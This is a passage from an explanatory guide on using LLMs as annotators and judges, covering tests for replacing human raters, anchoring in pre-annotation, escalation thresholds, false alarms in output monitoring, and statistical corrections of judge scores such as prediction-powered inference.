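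*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports an LLM that passed the alt-test on 58 items, beating all three annotators. Its average kappa with them was 0.44, compared with 0.29 between annotators, so it agreed with them more than they agreed with each other. However, the low human agreement leaves some doubt about how good their labels were.

An average over many people can also hide a group that the LLM represents badly. In DICES-350, 123 people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed the AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues drew the panels from all the annotators. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three models all failed among Latinx annotators. They failed narrowly, and a model tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance, so the result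 is a reason to collect more labels from Latinx annotators before relying on these models.

None of the tests can detect a mistake that the people and the LLM share. If hurried annotators all accept "in May" in the library summary, an LLM that checks the article will disagree with them and may look wrong. The AltRA-Test simulations modelled a version of this problem by giving each item a tempting wrong label. All the better LLMs passed when both they and the people were drawn to that label, but 91% passed when only the people were drawn to it, so resisting the common mistake made an LLM slightly less likely to pass. Texts with planted errors can reveal such shared mistakes.

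When human raters hardly agree, passing the AltRA-Test is almost no evidence that an LLM can replace one of them. Suppose human agreement is 0.03 and the LLM's labels are replaced with random ones. Two of the three pairs of labels in each mixed panel then include a random label, so agreement falls by about two thirds, to 0.01. That loss of 0.02 is well within the margin of 0.097. In simulations, random labels passed the test 62–92% of the time when human agreement was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1.

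Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below this level, so the totals of 71 and 95 passes may include some that mean little. On SOMOS, a set of ratings of synthetic speech with human agreement of 0.05, all seven audio models passed with their best prompts. A team whose raters agree this little should improve its rating guidelines or rater training before considering an LLM, unless it is studying the disagreement itself.

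### Replacing one rater or all of them

All three tests examine whether an LLM can replace one human rater while the others stay. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the grading of 631 German-language answers by economics and medicine students. Between two and five people had rated the answers on 103 criteria in total. The researchers tried 15 open models with 523 prompt configurations. On 91 of the criteria, replacing one person with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved alpha. LLMs passed the alt-test on 90 criteria.

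These are impressive results for models that a university can run on its own computers, which helps protect students' data. However, they come from the best of many combinations, and a single combination fixed in advance would probably do worse on new answers. The researchers conclude that LLMs can reduce graders' workload but still need to be validated against human ratings. Replacing one grader without lowering agreement doesn't show that a university could replace the rest.

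One reason is that agreement between the remaining people offsets part of the LLM's extra disagreement, which can't happen on a panel without people. On SummEval, agreement between two people is 0.60. If the LLM's agreement with each person were only 0.54, the average over the three pairs in a mixed panel would be 0.56, right at the limit. In general, a margin of 10% for a panel of three lets the LLM disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with each other, assuming that it uses each label about as often as they do.

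The remaining people can also outvote the LLM when it is wrong. If the three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate LLM leaves the majority at 90% if the LLM's mistakes are independent of theirs. But if the team replaces all three with runs of the same LLM that repeat each other's mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Three different LLMs would fall in between, depending on how many mistakes they share.

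The loss is greater for a type of error that the LLM always misses, such as a date in the wrong format. If each person independently catches 80% of these errors, a majority vote of three people catches about 90%. If the LLM replaces one person, the vote catches 64%, because both remaining people have to catch the error. A majority vote of three LLM runs catches none. When these errors are rare, replacing one person hardly changes alpha, so the LLM can still pass the test.

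Whether a pass is enough therefore depends on what the LLM would replace. If a team would otherwise pay one person to label each text, the test makes the right comparison. If the team would use the majority vote of three people, it needs to compare the LLM with that vote. One way is to have six people label each text in a sample and use the majority vote of three as the standard. The team can then check whether the LLM matches that standard as often as the majority vote of the other three does. For 100 texts, this takes 600 human labels, twice as many as a test for replacing one rater.

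## Dividing annotation between people and LLMs

An LLM that can't replace a team's annotators may still save them work. It can mark likely errors for people to correct, point out flaws to the person who gives the verdict, or judge the easy texts and leave the hard ones to people. It can also search thousands of outputs for a rare fault. The benefit depends on how carefully people check its output.

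### Correcting the LLM's marks

In pre-annotation, an LLM marks errors before the annotator opens the text, and the annotator then deletes, changes or adds marks. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) added this step to ESA, in which annotators mark error spans and their severities and then enter a score. GPT-4 made the initial marks with the GEMBA prompt, which tends to produce too many. The researchers preferred this to too few because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error. Professional translators edited the marks on English–German translations, then chose the score themselves.

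| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between one annotator's scores two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Most of the extra errors came from GPT-4, which marked 1.51 per segment. The annotators checked its work to some extent, deleting its mark in 28% of the segments where it had marked exactly one error. The unassisted figure of 0.45 is also low, since another group in the original ESA study marked 1.00 errors per segment without help.

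Skipping segments saves more time than pre-filling them. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of the segments, and annotators added none in 88% of those. If the researchers had given all these segments a score of 100 without showing them to annotators, only one pair of the 13 translation sources would have changed order. Skipping therefore works well for ranking, but it is riskier for a publisher who wants to skip proofreading, because annotators found errors in about one in eight of the segments where GPT-4 had found none. The true share may be higher, as people may read a segment less carefully when it has no marks.

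Riley and colleagues tried pre-annotation with MQM, using marks from GPT-4 and from a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on earlier annotations. Their annotators were professional translators who regularly do this work, and without pre-annotation they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. When given the automatic marks, they kept just under half unchanged, deleted about a quarter, and added nearly two new marks for each one they received. Correcting and adding to these marks took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese–English but only 2% less for English–German.

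Starting from automatic marks also improved the quality of the annotations. The researchers compared them with reference marks that other people had made by revising human annotations instead of automatic ones. Character-level F1 against this reference rose from 0.33 to 0.38 for Chinese–English and from 0.37 to 0.43 for English–German. Because the reference started from human annotations, the gain is less likely to come from suggestions shared with the reference. This is still possible, though, because the people who made the reference also revised another automatic system's marks on these texts. With a different human reference, the improvement was smaller, and one Chinese–English comparison showed none.

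### Anchoring

The main objection to pre-annotation is anchoring, people's tendency to move their judgments towards an answer they have already seen. An anchored annotator accepts suggested errors that aren't real and overlooks real errors that the LLM didn't suggest. Two annotators who accept the same suggestions will also agree with each other, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the annotations are better. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang et al., 2016) described the problem before LLMs existed. People who corrected a program's grammatical analysis of sentences produced worse annotations than people who worked without it, and the program looked more accurate than it was.

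*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect with 410 crowd workers. Five people assigned themes to each quote from community conversations, for example about people's reasons for getting vaccinated, and the researchers kept the themes that at least three had chosen. These themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when annotators saw no suggestions, and by 81–87% when other annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, whether or not those annotators were told that the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's F1 against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed. The suggestions also affected what a reader would learn from the data, since the number of quotes labelled as being about basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. Annotators with suggestions didn't work faster, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

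An LLM's suggestions can anchor experts too. *The LLM Effect*, a 2024 study, reports that expert annotators' agreement with an LLM rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions.

Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so some annotators may have accepted a reasonable reading they hadn't thought of. But people also accept wrong suggestions when there is a right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had written the suggestions and knew which were wrong. People caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the numbers from the wrong part of the table, but just 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. Reviewers of error annotations may have similar trouble when the LLM marks the right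 phrase but misapplies a category. People who liked AI missed more of the wrong suggestions, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

Riley and colleagues tested professional translators by adding false error marks to correct text. The annotators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. Individual annotators differed widely, and one English–German annotator left 79% unchanged.

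Evidence on overlooked errors is more encouraging. Zouhar and colleagues included control passages with random words, as in the original ESA study, and left those words unmarked in the AI suggestions. Annotators with AI help marked 71% of these passages, and annotators without it marked 56%, so the suggestions didn't stop them from reading the rest of the text. However, real errors are usually harder to notice than random words.

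How much people rely on suggestions also depends on the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance on automated advice and four that didn't. Over-reliance was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. A team should therefore be most cautious about pre-annotation when it uses crowd workers on an unfamiliar task.

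### Designs that limit anchoring

One remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the LLM's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The team can also compare the two answers to see what the suggestions changed. But annotators have to read the whole text without help, which loses most of the time the LLM would have saved, and the method doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts made an estimate and later received AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct a wrong estimate 29 times and to abandon a correct one 38 times.

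Rejecting a suggestion should take as little effort as accepting it. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggested figure, and those participants accepted more wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. In error annotation, a team can let people delete a suggested error with one click and no explanation.

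A team can also show reviewers where the LLM is unsure. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that such cues made people faster and more accurate at reviewing image labels. It also warns that reviewers may stop inspecting anything the cues don't highlight. The team can check for this by planting errors, as long as it both adds false marks and leaves some known errors unmarked.

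Whatever the design, annotators should label some texts without LLM suggestions. The team can use these labels to measure human agreement and to test LLM judges, since a judge will score too well against labels it helped produce. Zouhar and colleagues warn against testing automatic metrics on their assisted annotations for this reason. They also note that GPT-4 and the annotators it assisted both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. That system may have been the best, but it is safer to take suggestions from an LLM unrelated to the systems being compared.

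### Critiques for a human judge

An LLM can also describe possible flaws and leave the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

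Anchoring could have produced the longer lists, so the researchers asked writers to hide a flaw in some of the summaries. People given critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. The writers judged 71% of all assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as those people wrote alone.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did something similar for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs, and had experienced programmers edit its comments. These joint reviews were more thorough than reviews by programmers alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own reviews but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so the programmers helped mainly by removing bad comments.

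The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

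If people annotate before they see the LLM's output, it can't anchor their first answers. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 annotations about research papers, with GPT-4.1 mini's outputs for comparison. All 100 had already passed human quality control, but 26% were wrong, often because annotators had overlooked small details. A team can ask people to recheck only the items on which the LLM disagrees with them, though this won't uncover errors that the people and the LLM share.

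### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

In escalation, a judge decides the cases in which it is confident and passes the rest on. Choosing the confidence threshold is difficult. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets it using a calibration set, a sample of pairwise comparisons that people have already judged.

Suppose a team wants the judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the pairs it decides. The program begins with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold. It then computes an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, to allow for luck in the sample. With 500 calibration pairs, the results might be:

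| Threshold | Pairs decided | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% |

The program stops at 0.85, because the upper limit is above 10%, and uses 0.90. In general, if λ is the chosen threshold and α the acceptable disagreement rate, the method guarantees that:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

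The guarantee can fail if the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. The team chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of this, and the limits in the table use a δ of 10%. When the researchers relied on the observed rate instead of the upper limit, GPT-4 met an 85% target in 54% of 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena data. Their full method met it in 91%.

The method works with any reasonable measure of confidence, but with a poor one the judge can decide few cases. LLMs tend to be overconfident in pairwise verdicts. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt the judge several times with different examples of human preferences, to simulate several annotators, and average the probabilities. On one dataset, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 22 percentage points to under 10.

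They also used three judges in sequence to save money. Mistral 7B judged each pair first, GPT-3.5 judged the pairs Mistral wasn't confident about, and GPT-4 judged those still undecided. With the 85% target, the three judges decided 63% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. When GPT-4 judged every pair alone, it agreed with people on about 78% of them.

Jung and colleagues' method leaves the other 37% of comparisons undecided, but a team could send these to people, which would mean about 3,700 out of 10,000. These pairs are also harder for people. In a related test, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority's answer on the undecided pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the judges decided, so each undecided pair may need more than one annotator.

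The guarantee covers only the average over all decided pairs, so the judge may do much worse on a particular kind of text. It also concerns only agreement with people, who can be wrong, and it assumes that new texts resemble the calibration set. The method still met its targets on chatbots that weren't in the calibration set, but a new task or judge requires a new calibration set.

Confident errors are a more basic problem, because the judge never passes them to people for review. Asking more LLMs may not catch them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three LLMs repeated 73 of another judge's 84 confident errors. People should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

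### False alarms on rare failures

Teams also use LLM judges to monitor products after release, when nearly every output is good. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and a judge flags 95% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the good ones. It flags 95 of the 100 faulty outputs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, a precision of 16%.

| Faulty outputs caught | Good outputs cleared | Flags | Real faults among them | Precision |
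|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 100% | 95% | 595 | 100 | 17% |
| 95% | 99.5% | about 145 | 95 | 66% |

Clearing more of the good outputs raises the precision fourfold, while catching every fault hardly changes it. One way to clear more good outputs is to run the judge several times and flag an output only if it fails every time. If the runs were independent, three of them would reduce the 495 false alarms to about one and still catch 86 of the 100 faults. In practice, runs of the same judge repeat many mistakes, so the improvement is smaller.

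*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, dealt with this problem. Its LLM judges looked for faults such as false claims, excessive praise and mishandled safety issues, and analysts reviewed the flags. When the company had a second LLM re-examine 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use, the second LLM disagreed with 94% of them. An update to one judge's model also cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, although the product hadn't got worse.

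The company made three changes to 21 judges:

- **Unanimous panels.** For 16 of the judges, an output now has to fail three to five runs of the same model. The program stops at the first pass, so most good outputs need only one run.
- **A suitable model for each fault.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges most questions of tone and teaching, for example, while GPT-5.4 checks mathematics and structure.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the judge, a fault now has to be unambiguous, dominate the response, or be clear from the response as a whole. The old rubric for excessive praise failed any response with three phrases of praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's work.

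On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. The number of real faults among them rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. Requiring unanimity can only remove flags, so the extra real faults must have another cause. The company had also made some rubrics stricter about its priority faults. People reviewed all 88 of the later flags, whereas the company had used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones.

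To check that the judges still caught serious faults, the company wrote 570 synthetic examples, with 12 to 79 for each judge. All 21 judges caught every example meant for them. But the company made each example unambiguous and dropped borderline cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judges catch moderate faults. Some judges also had few examples, and a judge that catches 12 out of 12 could have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

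The precision figure also comes from the same cases that the company used to choose its settings, and the mix of faults in real use may differ from the mix in those cases. Rohlfs and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each change contributed. Five other judges, which checked whether responses followed long sets of instructions, weren't ready to deploy because they still raised too many flags.

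A team that makes its judges more lenient needs a way to find the faults they now miss, and randomly sampling unflagged outputs works poorly. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the judge misses 5 faults among 9,410 unflagged outputs, and a random sample of 300 has about a 15% chance of including any of them. MagicSchool keeps a separate, lower-priority queue for outputs that fail some runs but not all. Missed faults are probably more common in that queue, so people would find more of them by sampling it heavily. The delay in finding these faults is acceptable when the aim is to improve the product later, but Rohlfs and colleagues warn that unanimous panels would be inappropriate for a filter that has to stop harmful replies before students see them.

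## Correcting LLM scores with a small human sample

Teams often use an LLM judge to estimate one figure for a whole system, such as the share of its outputs that are good enough to publish. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. With so many labels, chance could move this figure by only about a percentage point. But if the judge is lenient, the figure is too high, and more labels from the same judge won't fix it.

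A small human sample can. Let people label a random 200 of the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 104 | 8 | 112 |
| People fail | 38 | 50 | 88 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 77% of the sample, but in 38 of the 46 disagreements it passed an output that people failed. People passed only 56% of the sample, and the team could report that figure and ignore the judge. The standard error of the 56% figure, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or 0.035. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 49% to 63%.

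Correction methods combine the human sample with the judge's 10,000 labels to try to narrow the interval. They make a judge's average usable despite the judge's errors, but as Omar and colleagues point out, they don't establish whether the judge can replace a human rater.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. With "pass" as the positive label, the judge's sensitivity is 104/112, or 0.929, and its specificity is 50/88, or 0.568. As in the example of the programming comments, the judge's pass rate p follows from these two rates and the true pass rate θ:

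p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.70 + 0.568 − 1) / (0.929 + 0.568 − 1) = 0.268 / 0.497, or about 54%.

The size of the correction depends on the raw figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to a judge that decided whether two peer-review comments made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the formula lowers a raw rate of 6% to about 3% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged. The paper prints raw and corrected rates side by side so readers can see the correction's effect.

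With few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. For such a batch, the formula returns zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

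Even with 200 labels the result is imprecise. Its standard error is the square root of:

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/88 + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/112] / (sens + spec − 1)²

N is the number of outputs, 10,000, and 88 and 112 are the numbers of outputs that people failed and passed. This gives a standard error of 0.056, much worse than the 0.035 from people alone. The method uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that people passed 56% of a random sample. It then divides by 0.497, which doubles the error.

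### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the difference between the judge's pass rate and people's on the shared sample, then subtracts it from the judge's overall pass rate. It doesn't need the two error rates. The judge passed 38 outputs that people failed and failed 8 that people passed, so its pass rate on the sample was too high by (38 − 8)/200 = 0.15. The corrected pass rate is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, or 55%.

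For the standard error, score each labelled output +1 if only the judge passed it, −1 if only people did, and 0 otherwise. These scores have a variance of 46/200 − 0.15², or 0.2075, so:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.2075 / 200) = 0.033

(Strictly, the first term should leave out the 200 labelled outputs, but this makes no visible difference.) The judge has barely improved on people alone, because plain PPI relies on it too heavily. To see this, write the estimate in another way:

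θ = 0.56 + λ × (0.70 − 0.71)

The judge passed 71% of the human sample but 70% of all the outputs, so the sample was probably slightly better than average. Plain PPI sets λ to 1, which subtracts the full percentage point from the human pass rate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++, a tuned version, uses the λ that minimises the standard error. People passed 73% of the outputs that the judge passed and 14% of those that it failed, a difference of 59 points. The difference would be 100 points if the judge always agreed with people. The best λ here is 0.58, close to the observed difference, and it gives an estimated pass rate of 55.4% for all the outputs.

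The tuned standard error is:

√[(0.56 × 0.44 / 200) × (1 − ρ² × (1 − 200/10,000))] = 0.030

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, and ρ² is 0.295. Without the judge, the team would need about 280 human labels to reach the same precision, about 80 more than with it.

### Confidence intervals for judged scores

The methods give these results on the same data:

| Method | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
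|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 0.005 | 69–71% |
| People alone | 56% | 0.035 | 49–63% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 54% | 0.056 | 43–65% |
| Plain PPI | 55% | 0.033 | 49–61% |
| Tuned PPI | 55% | 0.030 | 50–61% |

The interval based on the judge's scores alone is by far the narrowest and almost certainly wrong, because it accounts for chance in which outputs were sampled but not for the judge's mistakes.

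The 43–65% interval includes Lee and colleagues' recommended adjustment for small samples, which adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts used to estimate each of the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, their intervals contained the true figure about 95% of the time. Intervals from raw judge scores almost never did, except at a few values of that figure where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena win rates for six models, the corrected intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

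Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than estimating directly from the same human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854 even in the most favourable case, when half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) later compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples plain PPI always has a smaller error than the sensitivity-and-specificity correction, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that no standard method beats tuned PPI for pass-or-fail labels. Both results assume that the human-labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated.

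They then estimated how often voters on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and revealing only 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35–44 with plain PPI and 76–96 with sensitivity and specificity. An interval 96 points wide covers almost every possible win rate. But tuned PPI doesn't look useful here either, because the usual formula gives an interval of about 23–26 points from the 41 to 49 revealed votes per rival alone. The judges predicted these votes poorly, so they probably added little or nothing.

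Such formulas also become unreliable in small samples. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) advises switching to a bootstrap method below about 50 human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 labels for each system, and its accompanying software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

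### What the human sample has to look like

All these calculations assume that people labelled a random sample. Suppose the team instead picks 100 outputs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, to see plenty of both. People would pass about 73 of the first group and 14 of the second. Plain PPI would give 63.5%, and the correction by sensitivity and specificity would give 77%. The team can fix this by weighting the groups by their shares of all outputs, which gives 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.14, or 55% again. Uneven sampling can be more efficient than random sampling, for example when people label more of the outputs on which the judge's confidence is low, but only if the team records each output's chance of selection and uses a method that corrects for it.

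The judge's model, version and prompt must also stay the same for all 10,000 outputs and for the human sample. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the 15-point difference may no longer apply. As with the replacement tests, the team should develop the prompt on other texts. Arawjo warns that the correction will otherwise be too small.

### Reusing the correction for another system

Having paid for 200 labels on System A, a team will be tempted to use them for its other systems too. This works only if the right thing stays constant. Take two more systems, with their true pass rates known for the sake of the example:

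| | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 60% |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.929 and 0.568, as for A | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| Judge's pass rate | 83% | 60% |
| Corrected with A's sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 34% |
| Corrected with plain PPI and A's labels | 68% | 45% |

For System B, the correction by sensitivity and specificity is exactly right, because the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs are unchanged and only the mix of outputs differs. PPI's estimate is 12 points too low because System B has fewer bad outputs for the lenient judge to pass by mistake, so PPI subtracts too much. Lee and colleagues prefer the older sensitivity and specificity method for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

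The judge scores System C's outputs lower than equally good outputs from System A, perhaps because of their style. C is about 5 points better than A, but its raw score is 10 points lower. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the error, putting C 20 points behind, because the correction divides the gap by 0.497 and so doubles it. New human labels for C would solve the problem with either method.

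Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. Two judges assessed answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
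| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared sensitivity and specificity | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Sharing the error rates roughly doubled or tripled the worse model's apparent lead, and the resulting interval excluded the true difference. Only tuned PPI put the better model ahead, but it overstated that model's lead.

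Fiedler recommends checking J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each system before sharing a correction. In the biology test, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that the two systems shouldn't share a correction. But similar values of J aren't enough to justify sharing, because sensitivity and specificity must each match across systems. In the example above, J is 0.497 for System A and 0.50 for System C because the judge's lower sensitivity on C almost exactly offsets its higher specificity. Checking both rates takes human labels from every system, so sharing a correction saves much less labeling.

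High agreement with people doesn't remove the need for a correction either. Arawjo simulated a judge that favours long answers and had it compare two versions of a feedback tool, one of which was instructed to write plainly. Plain writing improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it, and the judge's scores differed by −0.08, even though its agreement with people looked excellent (an intraclass correlation of 0.83). With human labels for 15 items from each version, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

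In Arawjo's wider simulations with 1-to-5 scores, raw judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. Noise in a judge's scores makes its bias harder to detect, so when the scores are consistent, even a small bias looks statistically significant.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving from tuned PPI depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. With n human labels out of N outputs, the equivalent number of purely human labels is:

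n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

For the running example this gives 200 / (1 − 0.295 × 0.98), or about 280. Having the judge label more outputs could raise the figure to at most 200 / (1 − 0.295), or about 284, because precision is limited by how well the judge predicts people's verdicts. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in simulations was worth about 1.5 times as many human labels, and not using a judge below 0.2. The judge here falls in between, at 0.295.

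Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit that matters most for new models. Let b be the evaluated model's true pass rate and a the share of its outputs on which the judge agrees with people. Then:

if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

Since the saving can't exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²), a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses pass-or-fail labels and a simple random sample.

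The agreement rate alone is a very poor guide to how many human labels a judge will save, which is easiest to see with a strong model. Suppose 90 of the model's 100 outputs are good, and the judge is also right on 90. If the judge catches all 10 bad outputs but wrongly fails 10 good ones, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels without the judge. If it instead passes 5 bad outputs and fails 5 good ones, each label is equivalent to only about 1.25. If it passes everything, it is still right 90% of the time but saves no labels.

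In the running example, the judge agrees with people on 77% of outputs and the system's pass rate is about 56%, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. The saving from using the judge is still small because its correlation with people is low.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how far an LLM judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed on MMLU and MT-Bench. The reduction was less than a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far less. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the reduction was still below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

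The limit loosens as the judge gets better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. A weaker model can also be the better judge if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for instance because the judge has a correct reference. For open-ended work by the newest models, though, a team should plan to collect roughly as many human labels as before.

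### What to report

Fiedler and Arawjo both offer checklists, and they overlap a good deal. Readers need to know:

- which model judged the outputs, in which version, with what prompt and settings;
- how many outputs people labelled, how the team chose them, and whether people saw the judge's verdicts first;
- how well people agreed with each other, and how the team settled their disagreements;
- the judge's raw figure and its sensitivity and specificity, for each system separately;
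- which correction the team used, and whether any systems shared human labels;
- the corrected figure with its interval, and what the interval covers.

Agreement among annotators belongs on the list because every correction here treats the human label as the truth, so the interval doesn't account for annotators' mistakes.

For the running example, with invented details about the annotators, the report could read:

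The judge (model version and prompt in the appendix) passed 70% of 10,000 summaries. Two people labelled a random sample of 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their kappa was 0.72, and a third person settled their disagreements. The team had developed the judge's prompt on other summaries. Of the 200, 104 passed both the judge and the human review, 38 passed only the judge, 8 passed only the human review, and 50 failed both. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives a pass rate of 55% (95% interval 50–61%). The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the final human labels.

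The four counts take up one sentence, and with them a reader can recompute the judge's error rates and every correction in this section.
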